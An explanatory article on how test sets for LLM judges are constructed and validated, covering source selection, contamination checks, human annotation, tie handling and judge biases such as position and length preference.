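# How Test Sets for LLM Judges of Generated Text Are Built and Checked

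## What a judge benchmark contains and what it measures

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks texts, usually the output of other language models. Some judges are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, and others are trained for the task. A judge benchmark is a set of texts of known quality, used to measure how often a judge's verdicts are right. Researchers call this kind of testing meta-evaluation, because it evaluates an evaluator.

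An LLM judge is easy to set up. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reprints two typical prompts for judging news summaries. In one, the model receives an article and a summary and must rate the summary from 1 to 5 on four named qualities. In the other, it receives an article and two summaries and must choose the better summary. Almost any chat model will return an answer in the requested format, and a judge benchmark tests whether those answers are any good.

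### Why judges need testing

People may use these verdicts to choose between models. Arena (2026) ranks chatbots by having people compare their answers and vote. On 30 July the company introduced AutoEval, a service in which a trained model replaces the human voters. According to Arena, AutoEval ranks a new model in under an hour and is accurate enough to guide the choice between models, for instance to shortlist candidates before a full round of human voting.

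Judges also affect the models themselves. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes using judges to select high-quality texts for training and to label pairs of texts for preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better text of each pair. The judge's errors then enter the training data. If a developer releases a new version only when a judge scores it above the old one, those errors also affect which versions are released.

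Arithmetic doesn't need a judge, because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. But a news article has no single correct summary, and a remark in conversation has no single correct reply. Older automatic metrics dealt with this by counting the words a text shares with a human-written reference, a method that fails easily. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) joined the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset into a meaningless string of punctuation and small words, and used it as every reply. Its word-overlap score was 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model's.

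The references can be poor too. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate the reference summaries of a standard news dataset. The references averaged 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, while summaries by BART, a model from 2019, averaged 4.18. Many of the references were bullet points joined into a paragraph. A metric that scores summaries by their similarity to such references can therefore give higher scores to less coherent summaries.

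An LLM judge is useful largely because it can grade text without a reference answer, but the lack of a correct answer also makes its mistakes hard to see. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five models the same 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, on which Arena users had already voted, and ranked nine chatbots from each model's verdicts. They compared each ranking with the human one by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89, two larger Claude models 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna only 0.17.

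Without human labels, asking a second judge is only a limited way to catch a bad one. On 23 comparisons where the human votes clearly favoured one chatbot, Haiku and Flash-Lite always agreed with each other and were right 22 times. Haiku and Luna agreed on only eight of the 23, and were right on seven. The second judge therefore filtered out most of Luna's errors but left most comparisons undecided, and when two judges agree, a user still cannot tell whether the check has removed any errors. Judges can also share a mistake. In an analysis of twelve judges by Arena's research team, which Han and Kim cite, the human voter sided with a unanimous panel only 60.6 percent of the time. Some of that disagreement surely comes from the voters' own inconsistency, but the judges may also be at fault, since the same analysis (Arena, 2026) found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more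 often than humans do.

### The parts of a judge benchmark

The *source* is the input given to a model, such as an article to summarise or a user's prompt. The *target* is the text the model generated from it, which the judge must assess. One source normally has several targets, because testing whether a judge can distinguish good texts from bad ones requires both.

Most benchmarks specify which *aspect* of quality is being judged, because a text can be good in one aspect and poor in another, such as a summary that is well written but false. A *rating* is a quality level on a fixed scale, most often from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The *gold label* is the rating or preference that the benchmark treats as correct, but it is only as reliable as the annotators or procedure that produced it.

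In *pointwise* judging the model scores one target on its own, and in *pairwise* judging it chooses the better of two. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe drawbacks of both methods in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores may miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

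Scoring texts one at a time (pointwise) and comparing them side by side (pairwise) do not always give the same answer. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may score one text 5 and another 4, and then fail to prefer the first in a side-by-side comparison. A judge may also prefer a first text to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third. A benchmark result therefore applies to a judge only as it was asked in that test, and a good result on pointwise scoring is weak evidence of how well the judge compares pairs.

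### One article, four summaries

In an invented example, an article reports that a town council voted 7 to 2 to close the public swimming pool for repairs until March. The aspect being judged is factual consistency, meaning that the article supports everything in the summary. A judge scores each of the benchmark's four targets separately.

| Summary | Text | Gold rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
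| A | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the pool for repairs until March. | 5 | 4 |
| B | After a long debate, the council voted to close the pool until March. | 4 | 5 |
| C | The council voted 7 to 2 to close the pool for repairs until May. | 3 | 2 |
| D | The council voted to sell the pool to a developer. | 1 | 2 |

Four summaries make six pairs. The judge orders four of them correctly, placing both A and B above C and D. It gets A and B the wrong way round, perhaps because the long debate, which the article never mentions, sounds plausible. It gives C and D the same score, so it fails to separate a wrong month from an invented sale.

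Other ways of counting give different results for the same four scores. None of the scores equals its gold rating, so the judge gets zero on exact matches. But each score is off by only one point, so a measure that gives credit for near misses would give the judge some credit. If only neighbours in the quality order are compared (A with B, B with C, C with D), the judge gets one out of three, because easy pairs such as A and D drop out. A benchmark's designer therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before anyone can interpret a percentage.

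### Judging texts and ranking systems

So far the example is at the *item level*, which concerns whether the judge assesses individual texts correctly. Many users care more about the *system level*, which concerns whether the judge ranks the models that wrote the texts in the right order. Suppose four different systems wrote the four summaries, and the judge now scores their summaries of a hundred articles. Suppose also that system A's summary is better than system B's for every article. If the judge prefers A's summary on 60 articles and its 40 mistakes follow no pattern, it still correctly ranks A above B. If it instead gives higher scores for the plausible padding that B adds to every summary, it repeats the same mistake from article to article, and adding more articles only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

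A judge that agrees poorly with individual votes may or may not rank chatbots much as humans do. In Han and Kim's experiment, Haiku's agreement with individual votes was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Its ranking of the nine chatbots was still close to the human one. Luna's kappa was 0.05, and its ranking was poor even after averaging. The kappa values are low partly because each pair of answers has only one user's vote, and such votes are noisy.

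In an older and more extreme case, from dialogue, Mehri and Eskenazi's automatic metric had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of single replies and 1.0 with the human ranking of systems. The 1.0 is less impressive than it sounds because the metric had to rank at most six kinds of reply, two of which were written by people and were far better than the rest.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the other. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, argue that testing a judge on single responses or pairs, without regard to which system wrote them, misses factors that affect how it ranks systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) supports this with experiments in which item-level results did not always carry over to system ranking. It also notes that item-level datasets usually have more careful human labels but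 cover few systems, and that some cannot be used to test system ranking because they do not record which system wrote each response.

The terms "global" and "local" have different meanings in different papers. *JudgeArena* (2026) uses "global" for agreement on rankings of systems and "local" for agreement on single instructions. Hu and colleagues use "global" for assigning texts to broad quality levels and "local" for telling apart texts that differ only slightly.

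### From summarisation metrics to judge benchmarks

The first sets that researchers used to test LLM judges predate LLM judges. Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval to test 14 automatic metrics, most of which compare words or word meanings. They picked 100 articles at random from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories, and took a summary of each from 16 neural summarisation systems, which gives 1,600 targets. Three expert annotators rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

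- coherence: the sentences build on one another and form an organised whole;
- consistency: the article supports every statement;
- fluency: the individual sentences are grammatical and well formed;
- relevance: the summary selects the important content and leaves out the rest.

Five crowd workers also rated each summary, but their average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', and Fabbri and colleagues tested the metrics only against the experts' ratings. The metrics matched those ratings especially poorly on coherence. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference, ranked the 16 systems in an order almost unrelated to the experts' coherence ranking (a tau of 0.07).

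For dialogue, Mehri and Eskenazi did similar work with conversations from the Topical-Chat corpus. They took 60 conversation contexts with six replies each. Four replies came from a single model under different settings for choosing its next word, one was the original human reply, and one was a new reply written by a person. Three annotators labelled every reply for overall quality and five narrower aspects, such as whether it was interesting and whether it used a given fact.

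In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench to study the judge itself. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them, which produced about 3,000 votes. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85 percent of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. This result did much to make LLM judges respectable. But when ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with humans fell to 66 percent, about the same as between humans. Agreement also rose from 70 percent when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100 percent when they were very unequal, so a test set with many unequal pairs will make any judge look better.

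Since then researchers have built sets specifically to test judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses the same pairs of responses to compare prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models, which give each response a number. Newer sets cover long outputs (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026) and several languages (*PRIMEAPE*, 2026). *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on whole conversations. Its designers generate each pair so that one conversation is unambiguously worse, instead of asking humans which is better.

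### The running example and the steps of construction

Hu and colleagues built a new benchmark from older test sets and documented the process in enough detail to follow from start to finish. They kept the sources of SummEval and Topical-Chat but replaced the targets, because the old ones came from outdated systems and a judge's training data may have included the published texts and ratings. Language models wrote the new targets, including versions deliberately made worse by adding chosen flaws (error injection), and the construction required no new human ratings. One part of the benchmark has ratings on the original scales, and the other has unrated sequences of texts in a known order of quality.

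Most judge benchmarks are built and used in the same way. The designers choose the sources, then obtain targets of differing quality, either by collecting model outputs or by deliberately making worse texts. They give the targets gold labels and balance the set so that no quality level dominates. Then they run judges on the set and compute the judges' agreement with the labels.

At that point the set yields numbers, which is easily mistaken for being finished. Three questions remain:

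1. **Are the labels right?** If a gold label is wrong, the benchmark marks down the judges that get the item right.
2. **Can something pass the set without judging quality?** If the better text is usually the longer one, a program that counts words will do well. MT-Bench has surface shortcuts of this sort.
3. **Do the results carry over to use?** A judge that handles news summaries well may still fail on medical advice. Bavaresco (2025) recommends checking a judge against human annotations for the specific task before deploying it there.

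## Choosing the source inputs

The source inputs limit what a judge benchmark can show, even if all its labels are right. Designers mostly choose among five options: keep the inputs of an older benchmark, pool several labelled datasets, use questions with checkable answers, collect new prompts from users, or start from documents in a chosen field. The options differ in cost, in the errors they carry over from earlier work, and in how likely the items are to have appeared in the judge's training data.

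### How test items get into training data

Contamination occurs when test items appear in a model's training data. How much it distorts a judge's score depends on which parts of an item were in that data. If only the source was included, the judge may already have learned the facts of an article, but if the target and gold label were included too, it can repeat the label without judging the target.

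Test items can enter a model's training data in many ways. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists scraped benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems, training sets with benchmark-like questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that users enter test questions into chatbots, and those conversations may later become training data. Restricting access to a benchmark helps only partly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that restricted items can still reach a model indirectly, for instance when it learns from another model's outputs.

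The usual check for overlap with training data searches for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. An 8-gram search takes little compute, but it misses paraphrases and translations, and it cannot match a prompt of fewer than eight words. It also needs access to the training data, which many developers do not publish. For a closed judge, a designer can search only public datasets and otherwise has to rely on dates, which are a useful hint. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a check in which a language model compared training samples with benchmark questions. The matches were concentrated in a few benchmarks, and eight benchmarks, most of them recent, had none.

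### Keeping old sources and replacing the targets

Hu and colleagues reused the sources from SummEval and Topical-Chat but paired them with new targets, because a judge benchmark mainly tests the judge on the targets. They present this as a way to avoid contamination. It also saves work, since the existing aspects and rating scales still fit the sources.

The argument holds for the old labels, because a judge that memorised SummEval's published ratings cannot recall a rating for a summary that did not exist then. Some evidence also suggests that seeing a prompt in training need not raise a score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained reward models on 80,000 preference pairs and then learned that about 5,000 of the prompts might overlap with RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models. They removed the affected pairs and retrained with the same settings, and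 the scores went up. But the removed pairs may have been poor training data, in which case removing them could have hidden a small benefit from contamination. The cleaned dataset still contained 445 overlapping prompts, down from 5,402, so the experiment compared two levels of contamination.

Source articles old enough to be in a judge's training data can inflate its score on factual consistency. If a summary misstates the death toll of a well-known earthquake, a judge trained on the correct figure can catch the error without using the article. Its score will then overstate how well it checks summaries of news published after its training. Relevance has a similar problem, because the training data may also include the article's published summary, which reflects what the editors thought important. Old articles are much safer for testing fluency, since familiarity with an article hardly helps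 a judge spot a badly formed sentence.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models answer from memory instead of from a supplied text. Selvam and Ghosh changed one fact in a set of reference passages and told three models to answer questions from those passages alone. Of 897 answers, 22 gave the original fact instead of the changed one, and another 53 gave both. That is a small share, but the models were writing answers rather than judging them, and their memory contradicted the text. When a judge compares a true article with a false summary, its memory agrees with the article, so memory can help it find errors without anyone noticing. A direct test would be to hide the article and see how many factual errors the judge still finds.

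Hu and colleagues also used the old ratings to rate many of their new targets, by comparing the targets with anchors, which are already rated texts from the original benchmark. The annotators who produced those ratings for Topical-Chat barely agreed with each other. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for Topical-Chat, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Hu and colleagues favoured anchors on which the human ratings and GPT-4o's agreed, which should remove much of this noise, but probably not all.

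Reusing old sources is reasonable for comparing judges on fluency or coherence. Articles published after the judges' training data ends would be better for comparing them on factual consistency. Results from the rebuilt SummEval apply to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, and any wider claim needs other evidence.

### Pooling labelled datasets

Bavaresco and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH by combining 20 existing human-labeled datasets, with more than 70,000 items in all. This breadth is useful because a judge that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 on ordinary instruction-following pairs and -0.24 on a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies.

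A pool of many datasets can still be narrow if a few of them supply most of the items. According to the published sizes, four translation datasets supply about 54,000 of JUDGE-BENCH's items, three quarters of the total, while a dataset of generated recipes supplies 52. An average over all items would mostly reflect how well a judge rates translations. Bavaresco and colleagues avoid this by scoring each dataset separately and then averaging the scores.

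The quality of the pool also depends on the datasets in it. Agreement between annotators ranges from perfect on a set of logic problems to 0.11 on a set of news summaries and 0.08 on Topical-Chat. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not recheck the quality of the datasets they reused, or how well those datasets represent real tasks. They mark four of the 20 datasets as leaked, including SummEval, and two as not leaked, but give no contamination status for the other 14.

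Some items are human-written sentences from linguistics publications or human replies from telephone conversations. Every model agreed better with the human labels on human-written text than on model-written text. The tasks also differ, so authorship may not be the cause. Still, a benchmark for judges of generated text should leave out human-written items or report them separately.

### Questions with checkable answers

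If a question has a known answer, the gold label does not depend on an annotator's taste. *JudgeBench* uses such questions, and so do Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) in part of *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models and LLM judges. For the mathematics questions, they took the most common answer among several models as correct, then checked every item by hand. Automatic matching was too unreliable because answers to users' own questions vary in units, rounding and wording.

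Malik and colleagues also made ordinary user prompts checkable by adding a constraint that a program can verify, such as answering without the letter "u". They removed constraints that made no sense for the prompt, such as a rule about variable names in a question unrelated to code. They also dropped the strictest ones, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them made the answers much worse, and a poor answer that follows the rule is not clearly better than a good one that breaks it.

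Contamination is a serious risk because the best-known question sets are widely available. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models reaching near-perfect scores on the mathematics sets MATH and GSM8K by memorising answers. A judge that has memorised the answer can pick the response that ends with it and ignore the reasoning. Errors in the parent set's answer key also carry over into the gold labels. A good result shows that the judge can recognise correct answers, but it is little evidence that the judge can tell which of two correct explanations is clearer.

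### Collecting fresh prompts

About 70 percent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. Malik and colleagues sorted the prompts with a model that rates text quality and a classifier that identifies topics, and inspected them by hand. This gave around 3,000 prompts, which further checking and filtering cut to 1,865. Malik and colleagues also compared the prompts with 20 widely used evaluations to ensure that none overlapped. Even unpublished prompts needed this check because, according to Lambert, WildChat overlaps with safety evaluations.

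Fresh prompts also avoid overlap with the tests used on chatbots. Suppose a developer uses a judge to train a chatbot and then measures the chatbot on a standard test. If the judge benchmark took its prompts from that test, the judge's benchmark score and the chatbot's test score may correlate partly because they share prompts. RewardBench had this weakness. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that many of its pairs came from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which developers also use to test chatbots.

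Leading models scored 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The new benchmark is harder by design, so the drop is not necessarily due to contamination of the older one. It asks for the best of four responses instead of two, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50 to 25 percent. The ranking of the models is more informative. For 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, scores on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.97. This overstates the agreement, because the 17 included three very weak models trained on deliberately reversed preferences, and such outliers raise a correlation. The correlation was weaker for models from other developers, and Malik and colleagues suspect that some of these had been tuned to the older benchmark. An n-gram search would not necessarily find that kind of tuning.

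The prompts in RewardBench 2 are only partly new, and they are not a plain sample of what users ask. The benchmark takes 450 safety prompts from an existing dataset, CoCoNot, and adds another 102 prompts written with help from AI models. It leaves out some types of safety request on which opinions differ, including subjective and underspecified ones. For the factuality section, it discards about 30 percent of the items because two language models disagreed about the answers. These filters make the labels more reliable, but they probably also remove many of the hardest cases for judges.

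Prompts can be assumed new to a model only until the test set is released. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* warns that copies of new benchmarks quickly appear in other repositories, forums and datasets. Rewriting old items also helps only for a time, because a fixed set can leak later. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* notes this about a transformed version of RewardBench. A designer who wants the set to last can keep part of it private or replace the prompts regularly.

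### Starting from documents in a chosen field

When a judge will check answers against particular documents, such as a hospital's guidelines, it makes sense to build the test set from those documents. Selvam and Ghosh built their test this way from GaRAGe, a dataset of 2,366 questions with more than 35,000 reference passages. They used only examples with a genuine request for information, a validated human answer and at least two passages labelled as answering the question. They selected 300 records, and their main results use only the 275 that passed all five checks on the changed facts.

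A judge may already know the facts in a public document without reading it, as with old news articles. One of the records, for example, concerns the 48 percent rise in attendance at US women's basketball games in 2024. Internal or very recent documents are safer. The designer also has to look for passages that are out of date or contradict one another, since these may give a judge good reason to object to an answer whose gold label is "correct".

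Results from a test set hold for the field its inputs come from, and perhaps not far outside it. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o's kappa on the safety of medical answers was only 0.01. The scoring method may explain part of this, because many models gave explanations instead of verdicts on medical items, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable replies with random labels. But a judge that gives no verdict is also useless for the task, and a test on general questions might never have revealed the problem.

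### Selection rules

After choosing where inputs will come from, a designer must decide which ones to keep. For its English part, *PRIMEAPE* took 25 instructions from each of AlpacaEval's four sources, favouring those that need no specialist knowledge, and added 25 news articles from the shortest quarter of a collection. Such rules make annotation cheaper and more reliable, but the resulting test set does not cover specialist questions or long articles, where judges may do worse.

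Drawing equal numbers of inputs from each task type gives rare tasks enough items to be scored separately, but the overall average then reflects an artificial mix of tasks. Estimating how a judge would do on a real service requires weighting each task's score by how often users ask for that task.

Other rules are meant to limit contamination. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a benchmark drawn from the validation portions of existing datasets, because developers usually leave those out of training. This takes no extra work, but it protects the benchmark only if developers did leave them out. For open-ended prompts, ordinary overlap checks raise many false alarms, since long writing tasks share stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts every exact match, but counts a partial match only if the two prompts also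 share something specific, such as a title, a name or a source document. In a pool of 12,999 training prompts, this rule flagged 27. The paper uses the rule to clean training data, but a benchmark designer can apply it to candidate sources.

### More sources or more targets per source

Benchmarks of similar size can rest on very different numbers of sources:

| Benchmark | Sources | Targets per source | Total |
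|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt SummEval, rated part | 100 articles | 15 for each of 4 aspects | 6,000 targets |
| Rebuilt Topical-Chat, rated part | 60 conversations | 10 for each of 5 aspects | 3,000 targets |
| PRIMEAPE, English part | 125 instructions | 5 | 1,242 pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 4 in most sections | over 7,000 targets |

Using many targets per source saves annotators time, because they read the article once and can then rate several summaries. It also allows finer comparisons. The unrated part of Hu and colleagues' SummEval rebuild has sequences of 16 summaries of the same article, in which each summary has one more flaw than the one before. Such a sequence can be used to measure how small a difference the judge can detect, but only for that article.

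The total number of verdicts overstates how much evidence there is. If an article mentions two people with the same surname and the judge mixes them up, it may misjudge most of the 15 summaries of that article, so that one misunderstanding counts as a dozen errors. For a single aspect, the rebuilt SummEval yields 1,500 verdicts on 100 articles. These would be worth about as much as 100 independent verdicts if the judge's mistakes depended entirely on the article, and 1,500 if the article made no difference. The actual number is somewhere in between and depends on the judge and the aspect.

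Comparing responses in pairs also links the results. Five responses to one instruction make ten pairs, and each response appears in four of them, so one odd response can affect four results. PRIMEAPE's 1,242 English pairs come from only 625 responses. Selvam and Ghosh accounted for such links in their margins of error by resampling whole records rather than single verdicts.

Separate benchmarks can also share prompts, in which case they are not independent tests of a judge. Malik and colleagues point out that RM-Bench, ReWordBench and M-RewardBench all reuse RewardBench's prompts.

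With a fixed budget, adding sources first usually makes sense, with just enough targets for each to cover the range of quality. More targets per source are worthwhile when the aim is to study fine distinctions or when suitable sources are scarce, as they may be in a specialist field.

### Drawing and documenting the pool

1. Write down where the judge will be used, including the tasks, languages, text lengths and fields. Collect candidate sources that match.
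2. Divide the candidates by task and length, and draw at random within each group. Draw more than needed; RewardBench 2 kept about 60 percent of its initial prompts.
3. Fix the exclusion rules before looking at any judge's scores, and record how many sources each rule removes.
4. Remove near-duplicates. Search for overlap with public benchmarks and with any judge training data that is available, and report the matching rule along with the result.
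5. Give every source an identifier and attach it to all its targets. If part of the set is for tuning prompts and part for testing, keep all targets of a source in the same part.
6. For each source, record its origin, date and licence. If it comes with human labels, keep the instructions the annotators received and, where possible, each annotator's own rating, as JUDGE-BENCH does.
7. Set some sources aside unpublished, so that a later test can show whether scores on the public ones have risen for the wrong reasons.

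## Collecting real model outputs and human labels

The traditional way to build a judge benchmark is to run several models on each chosen source and pay people to assess the results. The labels record what people thought of real model outputs, but the method is slow and expensive, and the annotators often disagree. *PRIMEAPE* (November 2026), a well-documented example, collected responses from five models to instructions in seven languages and had annotators compare the responses in pairs and explain every choice in writing.

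### Picking models and producing targets

The models should cover the range of output quality that the judge will evaluate in use. Very unequal models make the test too easy, as with many MT-Bench pairs, but if the models are all about equally good, most pairs are close to a tie and small annotation errors decide the gold label. Including models from the same families as the judges also lets the designer test whether a judge favours outputs from its own family.

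For English, the PRIMEAPE team used responses from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 70B. For 100 of the 125 English instructions, they took responses that the AlpacaEval project had published. They generated the other 725 responses, mostly with newer models for the six other languages, for an estimated $2.

Reusing old responses therefore saved very little money. It also means that all the English responses come from models released in 2023 and 2024, while a judge in late 2026 mostly has to assess much stronger models, whose mistakes are rarer and harder to spot. And because the models differ between languages, a judge may score better in Hindi than in English for reasons that have nothing to do with the language.

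Some designers add a human-written text to the model outputs. For example, *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) describes a set of summaries of product reviews that covers 32 products, each with 12 summaries written by models and one written by a person.

### Writing the guidelines

Guidelines have to turn a word such as "naturalness" into a question that different annotators will answer in the same way. PRIMEAPE asks annotators to compare two responses on five criteria: which better completes the user's request (relevance), which is more human-like (naturalness), which is more truthful, which is less harmful (safety), and which is better overall. For each criterion, they choose response A, response B or a tie, and explain their choice in two or three sentences written without help from AI. Reviewers can use these explanations to spot annotators who misunderstood the task, and researchers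 can compare them with the reasons an LLM judge gives.

The guidelines also told annotators to reject a comparison in any of these cases:

- the instruction was unclear or needed specialist knowledge;
- checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes;
- the annotator did not feel confident;
- either model refused to answer.

Annotators tend to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators checked summaries for individual units of content instead of rating each summary as a whole. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers who rated SummEval. But this method checks only which facts a summary contains, not how well it is written.

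If annotators give ratings, the designer also has to choose a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares three scales on several benchmarks and reports that agreement between humans and LLM judges was highest on a 0-to-5 scale in most cases. This finding is weak guidance, because a scale can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

When annotators compare two outputs, the most important choice is whether to allow ties. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices cannot reveal how ambiguous an item is. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, all 100 may have had a real preference, or only 20 may have had one, all for A, while the other 80 saw no difference and split evenly.

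Giving raters an option for items with more than one reasonable answer also saves money. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated human raters and used their ratings to choose between judges. When raters had this option, one rating per item worked as well as three.

### Choosing and training annotators

The choice of annotators can matter more than the wording of the guidelines. *LongEval* (2023) reports a qualification test in which candidates judged whether a summary contained a planted error. Crowd workers who had passed the platform's quality filters were right 62 percent of the time and barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.15). Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

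The original SummEval ratings (Fabbri et al.) include an example of how expert and crowd ratings differ. Experts gave a summary containing the phrase "camera camera camera" an average of 1.7 for fluency, and gave a clean summary of the same story 5.0. Crowd workers also rated the first summary lower, but by a much smaller margin, with averages of 2.8 and 3.4.

PRIMEAPE used 15 in-house annotators, all with native or near-native command of the languages they worked in. Each completed five training examples, and the annotation lead checked their understanding before letting them start. The lead then reviewed the English, French and Spanish work, while the annotators for the other languages reviewed one another's. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average and annotators earned an average of $25 an hour, so labeling the whole set took about 440 hours and cost about $11,000, not counting review.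 That cost probably explains why each comparison had only one annotator.

Other projects use several annotators and a second round of scoring. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, three raters with experience in the field scored every product-review summary on seven qualities. If two raters differed by two points or more, the raters discussed the summary and scored it again. SummEval's experts also had a second round, after which Fabbri and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.71.

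Discussion helps annotators catch misreadings, but a confident annotator can also persuade the others to change their ratings. Agreement measured after the discussion then overestimates how much independent readers agree. It makes sense to keep the ratings from before the discussion and report agreement both before and after.

### Rejected comparisons and ties

PRIMEAPE began with 245 instructions and 2,450 comparisons, ten per instruction. Annotators rejected 245 comparisons, which left 2,205 comparisons on 243 instructions.

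Rejection rates varied widely between languages. Spanish lost 114 of its 200 comparisons, French 97 and Norwegian 26. English lost 8 of 1,250, and Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba lost none. The six smaller sets started from the same 20 instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain the differences among them. The responses differed between languages, which may be part of the reason, but the annotators probably also differed in how strictly they applied the rules.

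The share of ties varies just as much:

| Criterion | Ties overall | Language with fewest ties | Language with most ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | French, 4.9% | Norwegian, 64.9% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | Hindi, 2.5% | French, 95.1% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | Yoruba, 28.0% | Spanish, 98.8% |
| Safety | 94.6% | Hindi, 85.5% | French and Urdu, 99.0% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | Hindi, 2.0% | Urdu, 33.5% |

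Some of these differences may be real, since a model can write equally natural French every time and still vary a lot in Hindi. But with 15 annotators covering seven languages, a language's figure may largely reflect how two or three people used the tie option. The safety labels are of little use for testing whether a judge can pick the safer response, because only about one comparison in twenty has a winner. The ban on refusals probably contributed, since refusing is one of the main ways responses to a risky request differ.

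Using separate criteria was worthwhile because it revealed mixed preferences that a single overall preference would have hidden. In 225 comparisons, about 10 percent, the annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another.

The human labels may also show an order effect. When annotators chose a winner, they chose response A 58 to 64 percent of the time on every criterion except safety. They may have favoured the response they read first, or the better responses may have appeared first more often. Either way, a judge that favours the first response gets a small advantage on this set.

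### Results for twelve judges

PRIMEAPE tested twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are already dated. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 68.8 percent accuracy, beat the 66.0 percent that a judge would score by always giving the most common human label.

Accuracy is a poor measure when so many labels are ties. The team relied mainly on macro-F1, which averages a judge's separate scores for A, B and tie, giving each label equal weight. On this measure the constant guess gets 28.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.4, GPT-5 46.8 and the open model Qwen3-32B 46.5. The better judges can tell the labels apart, but they declare far too few ties. On safety in Yoruba, three judges were right only 6 percent of the time because they almost always named a winner.

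The judges also made many of the same errors. The best five agreed with one another more (a kappa of 0.46) than with the annotators (0.28), and on 8.9 percent of comparisons all five gave the same verdict against the human label. In most of those cases they picked a winner where the annotator had marked a tie. The judges probably share a bias, though some of these labels may be annotator mistakes, and with one annotator per comparison nobody can tell how many. Combining the five judges by majority vote scored 48.9, slightly worse than Gemini alone.

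Small changes in the set-up affected the results. The team tried three prompt wordings, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. Asking judges for reasons raised the average macro-F1 by 1.4 points when they assessed all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately.

The judges' reasons did not help expose wrong verdicts either. When a judge was wrong, people who read only its reasons inferred its wrong verdict 87 percent of the time and the correct verdict 2 percent of the time. The judges' arguments supported their conclusions, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

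The team also measured three familiar biases:

- **Position.** After the two responses swapped places, only 64.8 percent of verdicts stayed the same. Judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0 percent of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2 percent. The stability of verdicts ranged from 31 percent for the small model Qwen2.5-7B to 87 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.
- **Length.** Judges chose the longer response 64.9 percent of the time and humans 60.2 percent. For overall quality there was no gap when the lengths were similar, but it reached 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses also differ in content, so length may not be the whole cause.
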